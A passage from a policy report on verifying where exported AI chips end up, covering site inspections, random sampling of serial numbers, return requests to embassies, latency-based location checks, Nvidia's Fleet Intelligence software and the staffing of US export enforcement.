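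A report can also be used to check the recipient. The exporter or an auditor collects the buyer's registration number, its addresses, and the names of its owners and directors, then compares them with the Entity List and other official lists. Commercial software can search for hidden links between companies, but it will miss links that aren't in its data. Avellar and Grunewald recommend screening buyers this way before a sale. BIS could run the same search afterwards on every recipient named in a disposal report to catch sellers who skipped the search or ignored its results.

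### Visits and video

An inspector needs to know what should be in the building. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the owner send an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery logs and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. BIS's files are of limited help because they show everything a company has received, including chips it no longer has. A visit can be useful even without a list if the building is plainly too small for the hardware its owner has bought.

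On arrival, the inspector compares the guides' credentials with the names sent in advance, checks the labels for tampering, and confirms that the equipment works. Reading a serial number tests only the label. Attestation is a stronger test, in which a switched-on chip proves its identity with a secret cryptographic key stored inside it. Attestation takes longer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest screening the chips by serial number and confirming the result by attestation.

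Auditors can inspect a data center by video instead of traveling to it. Fixed cameras can monitor the racks continuously, much as IAEA cameras in tamper-indicating cases monitor nuclear material. Where fixed cameras are impractical, staff can carry a camera through the building as an auditor directs them. The newest danger is that AI could generate a fake live feed of a data center full of chips that are actually somewhere else. The auditor can make this harder by making requests that staff could not have prepared for, such as opening a rack chosen on the spot or holding up a code.

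Avellar and Grunewald also want cameras that prove their identity with a key stored in the hardware, and they would place every fixed camera in view of another. Cameras built for the IAEA are not on sale. The commercial model that Avellar and Grunewald consider suitable has the necessary security hardware, but they could not confirm that it records the time and place of filming.

Owners can also refuse to cooperate, as Megaspeed allegedly did. In the autumn, Huang defended Nvidia's dealings with the company and claimed to have "counted every one" of the GPUs it had deployed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In December he told senators that Megaspeed had blocked some attempts to inspect shipments, and that Nvidia's general counsel had then put the company on the no-sale list. Both statements may be true, since the first is about deployed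 chips and the second about shipments, but if so, the count covered only the chips Nvidia could reach.

A count also goes out of date. In December 2025, Nvidia promised to revisit Megaspeed's data centers. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá rastrear sus chips a los socios de nube* (2026) reports that Nvidia declined in November to say whether it had made any new inspections.

### How many chips to check

At the data center in the earlier stock balance, an inspector would have 12,455 serial numbers to read. A random sample can do most of the job. The inspector picks *n* serial numbers from the owner's list and asks to see those chips. If a fraction *f* of the listed chips is missing, each pick has a 1 − *f* chance of being a chip that is present. The chance that all *n* are present is about (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

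P ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^n

The table shows how many checks it takes to reach a 95 percent chance.

| Share of listed chips missing | Checks needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2.4% (300 of 12,455) | 123 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.03% (300 of 1 million) | about 10,000 |

Dividing 3 by the share of chips missing gives the approximate number of checks needed. That number depends hardly at all on the size of the site, so small losses at large companies are difficult to find. It takes 123 checks to detect the loss of 300 chips at the data center in the example, but about 10,000 to detect the same loss at a company with a million chips. At small sites the formula slightly overstates the number of checks, because the inspector never checks the same chip twice. If 5 of 100 chips are missing, 45 checks are enough.

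If all 59 chips in a sample are present, others may still be missing, but the sample would probably have revealed a loss of 5 percent or more.

The calculation assumes that the chips are chosen at random. If staff choose them, or the inspector reads labels on the nearest racks, a missing chip can never come up. Checking several chips in one server also adds less than it seems to, because chips are often removed a whole server at a time. Suppose 5 percent of a site's servers are gone and the inspector picks eight servers at random from the list, planning to check all 64 of their chips. The formula gives a 96 percent chance of finding a chip missing if these are 64 independent checks, but they amount to only eight, so the real chance is 34 percent.

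Sampling also assumes that the list is accurate. If the owner has reported a fake sale to hide the loss of 300 chips, those chips are no longer on the list, and every chip still listed will be present. A sample at the site cannot reveal this, so somebody has to ask the supposed buyer. Sampling also misses chips in a secret data center, just as IAEA inspections missed undeclared nuclear sites. After failing to detect Iraq's secret weapons program, the agency began to use a much wider range of information about each country. Baker found no known major failure of the strongest version of the IAEA's system, which lets the agency investigate suspect sites far more easily.

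The last assumption is that no missing chip has been replaced with a substitute. If inspectors recognize only a fraction *q* of substitutes, the chance of success falls to about 1 − (1 − *fq*)^*n*. With 5 percent of chips replaced and half the substitutes recognized, 59 checks give a 78 percent chance of success instead of 95 percent, and reaching 95 percent takes 119 checks. If inspectors can't recognize any substitutes, extra checks don't help. This is the main argument for attestation, since a secret key is far harder to copy than a label.

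### Asking for a chip back

BIS could also require owners to send chips in for inspection instead of sending inspectors to them. Under this proposal, it would pick serial numbers at random from a chip registry and tell the owners to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would give an owner little time to bring a chip back from another country, and using an established courier would make it harder to hide where the package came from. Staff would check the chip and return it. A late, missing or altered chip would lead to an investigation.

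Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption because data centers already replace failed chips, and they suggest that BIS lend a replacement while it has the original. The burden depends on how many chips BIS requests. At the Delta supercomputer's replacement rate, the data center in the example would replace about 54 chips a year. Testing whether 300 chips are missing would require removing 123, more than twice as many. The owner would also have to trust a courier with the chips, which are worth about $18,500 each second-hand if they are H100s.

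Return requests are much better suited to companies that may have diverted a large share of their stock. If a trader claims to hold 200 chips but has sent them all to China, one request is enough to show that the claim is false. If a fifth are gone, 14 requests will probably include at least one missing chip. The method also works on chips in a warehouse, which may have no racks to inspect and no network connection. With a registry, BIS could have asked Megaspeed for 59 specific chips out of the 50,000 that Nvidia could not at first find.

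The embassies would need secure storage and people who can recognize a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. Avellar and Grunewald would start in a few places with a high risk of diversion, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Building the registry is harder, because it needs reports from resellers abroad, some in countries that may not cooperate.

### Measuring distance by delay

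A chip's location can also be estimated from the time it takes to answer a message. A server called a landmark, whose location is known, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its answer with its own secret key, which shows that the answer comes from that chip, and the landmark measures how long the exchange took.

A signal in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 of them traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers:

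Maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2

The true distance is usually shorter, because cables take detours and the network equipment and the chip both need time to respond.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shenzhen. A reply in 30 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen or from Kuala Lumpur over a slow connection, so it is only a reason to look further.

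Using several landmarks narrows the area. Each measurement places the chip within a circle around a landmark, and the chip should be where the circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes more elaborate methods that use past measurements to estimate how delay relates to distance on particular routes. It treats the achievable accuracy around restricted countries as an open question, and accuracy matters most near borders. To prove that a chip is within 100 kilometers, a landmark must receive an answer within 1 millisecond, including the time the chip takes to sign it. Satellite links might do better, but owners would have to install antennas and somebody would have to pay for the service.

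The method is cheap. If the landmark network costs $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year and covers a million chips, it costs $2.50 to $12.50 a chip each year. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers a software-only system feasible in the near future and recommends combining it with a chip registry. The registry would record where each chip should be, so the measured delays could be checked against that location. Delay checks would be one way to satisfy the Chip Security Act if it becomes law.

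Determined owners can evade delay checks, so a good result is evidence of a chip's location but not proof. Some honest owners keep sensitive computers off the internet, so they could not take part and would need visits instead.

### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has software that can report on chips after they are sold. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional tool for monitoring a data center's GPUs. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* summarizes a Reuters report that the software could work out which country a chip was in from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

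The customer installs a small program on each server, which sends data about power, temperature, faults and the hardware itself to a service run by Nvidia. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the program's code so that customers can see what it collects. Once a day, or on request, the service can also verify by attestation that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its basic software. Nvidia's launch post presents the product as a management tool and does not mention using communication delay to locate chips, although customers can group their servers by location.

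Attestation works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The service can monitor chips from the previous generation, which includes the H100, H200 and H800, but cannot attest them, and it does not support the A100 at all. It could have attested the B300s in the Taiwanese case, but not the H800s in the Dell servers or the used A100s that sell for a premium in China.

Until recently, using the software was voluntary everywhere. In November 2026, Nvidia began to require it of companies in Southeast Asia that want to become official cloud partners, Tom's Hardware reported, citing Bloomberg. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips. But by default, customers using the software did not have to share their locations with Nvidia or the US government. An Nvidia spokesperson had said earlier that regulators who wanted the data would contact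 the customers directly, according to Infobae.

The tracking requirement that Nvidia announced on 30 November goes further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that some overseas AI cloud companies will have to use Fleet Intelligence to verify which chips they have, and where, for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has not said how it will enforce the rule or what happens to customers that break it.

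The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of those in use, since Nvidia shipped over 3 million to data centers in 2023 alone. The new requirement will raise the number covered, but it applies to companies that run AI clouds, so it would not apply to a trader like Earthmade, which allegedly bought servers only to send them abroad.

In his written testimony to the Senate, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described Fleet Intelligence as technology to "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", but said no company could stop smuggling alone. He has an interest in sharing the blame, but the software's design supports his claim. A smuggler's customer has no reason to install the software, so Nvidia is unlikely to receive a report from a smuggled chip's new location. The more likely sign of smuggling is that a chip that used to report every day stops reporting.

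### Chips that cannot answer

A chip can stop responding to location checks for many innocent reasons. It may have failed, or its owner may have switched it off, stored it, sold it or sent it for scrap. A location check cannot distinguish between these. The table shows what each method can establish about a chip in different conditions.

| Condition of the chip | Papers | Visit or video | Return request | Delay check |
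|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in a data center | Show that it arrived | Can confirm it is there | Can confirm the owner has it | Can confirm its approximate location |
| Switched off or in storage | May show where it went | Can confirm it, if the inspector knows the address | Can confirm the owner has it | No reply |
| In transit | Show the carrier and route | Nothing to see at the site | Owner cannot comply in time | No reply |
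| Declared destroyed | Certificate of destruction | Useful only if someone watched | Nothing to return | No reply, unless the claim is false |

The delay check works only on a chip that is running and online. Hardware changes owners in the other three conditions, which are the ones a disposal report describes. Location checks therefore cover the years a chip is in use, and reports fill in the days or months it spends between sites.

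Megaspeed again shows why the gap matters. In April 2026, its landlord in Malaysia ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity to another customer, according to Tom's Hardware. At 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip server, that is enough power for nearly 55,000 chips. It is unclear how many Megaspeed was running there. Any chips it had to remove would have stopped responding to location checks at the same time, and the checks could not have located them until somebody plugged them in again.

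Officials can use disposal reports to explain why chips have stopped responding, and later responses from the chips to confirm the reports. Suppose 300 chips stop responding on 9 March. If the owner's disposal report lists their serial numbers as sold that day, officials can ask the buyer when it expects to switch them on. If the chips then start responding from the buyer's data center, officials can close the case without a visit. If the report doesn't list them, or they are still silent months later, an inspector knows which 300 chips to ask to see.

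A reply from a chip that its owner has declared destroyed is much stronger evidence of a false report than a discrepancy between two sets of records, because the chip's own key identifies it. This check would catch only chips whose new users connect them to a monitoring system, so it is more likely to expose a dishonest recycler that sells to ordinary data centers than one that supplies smugglers. For chips that are never connected, officials would still depend on a witness to the destruction.

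### Who would do the checking

BIS has the legal power to inspect but has always been short of staff. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the agency in fiscal year 2027, more than double the $191 million that Grunewald and Fist reported in 2025. Avellar and Grunewald think even the full amount would not be enough, partly because BIS's technology is out of date.

BIS reportedly has six officers for East, South and Southeast Asia. If each made two visits a week for 48 weeks, they would manage 576 a year, and AI chips are only one of the many goods that BIS controls. Remote checks would let the agency save its visits for the cases that need them. Avellar and Grunewald would use delay checks as the routine first test, follow up anomalies by video, and send inspectors to the riskiest sites. They also suggest an online platform where companies upload their documents for initial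 review by a language model.

Sellers could do more of the inspections, as Nvidia now promises to. They know the hardware and can stop supplying customers that refuse to be inspected. But a seller that finds diversion loses a customer and may invite questions about its own conduct, so BIS would need some way to verify the sellers' inspections.

Licensed private auditors could do this work instead, though no such system exists yet for chip exports. IAPS's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement* proposes that BIS set the standards and accredit companies, which would then compete to provide audits at the lowest cost. Each auditor would follow a BIS-approved plan and face a penalty for failing to carry it out. BIS could require an audit as a condition of an export license, which would cover many new sales to Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries where chip exports now need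 a license.

IAPS estimates that three full-time staff could set up the program in two to five months and that 6 to 14 could run it, though it calls these figures highly uncertain. They are at least plausible for the paperwork, since BIS has done similar work under its Validated End User program. If 500 companies had one audit a year, each person running the program would review 36 to 83 audits. Investigating the audits that found problems would take more people.

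An auditor that depends on the company it inspects for future contracts has a reason to be lenient, and one of the Super Micro defendants allegedly looked for a "friendly" auditor. BIS could reduce this risk by assigning auditors itself and repeating some audits at random. By the same sampling formula, if 5 percent of an auditor's reports are false, BIS would have to repeat 59 audits to have a 95 percent chance of finding a false one. Those repeat audits would require a lot of travel from six officers, but BIS could do part of each one remotely using return requests and attestation.
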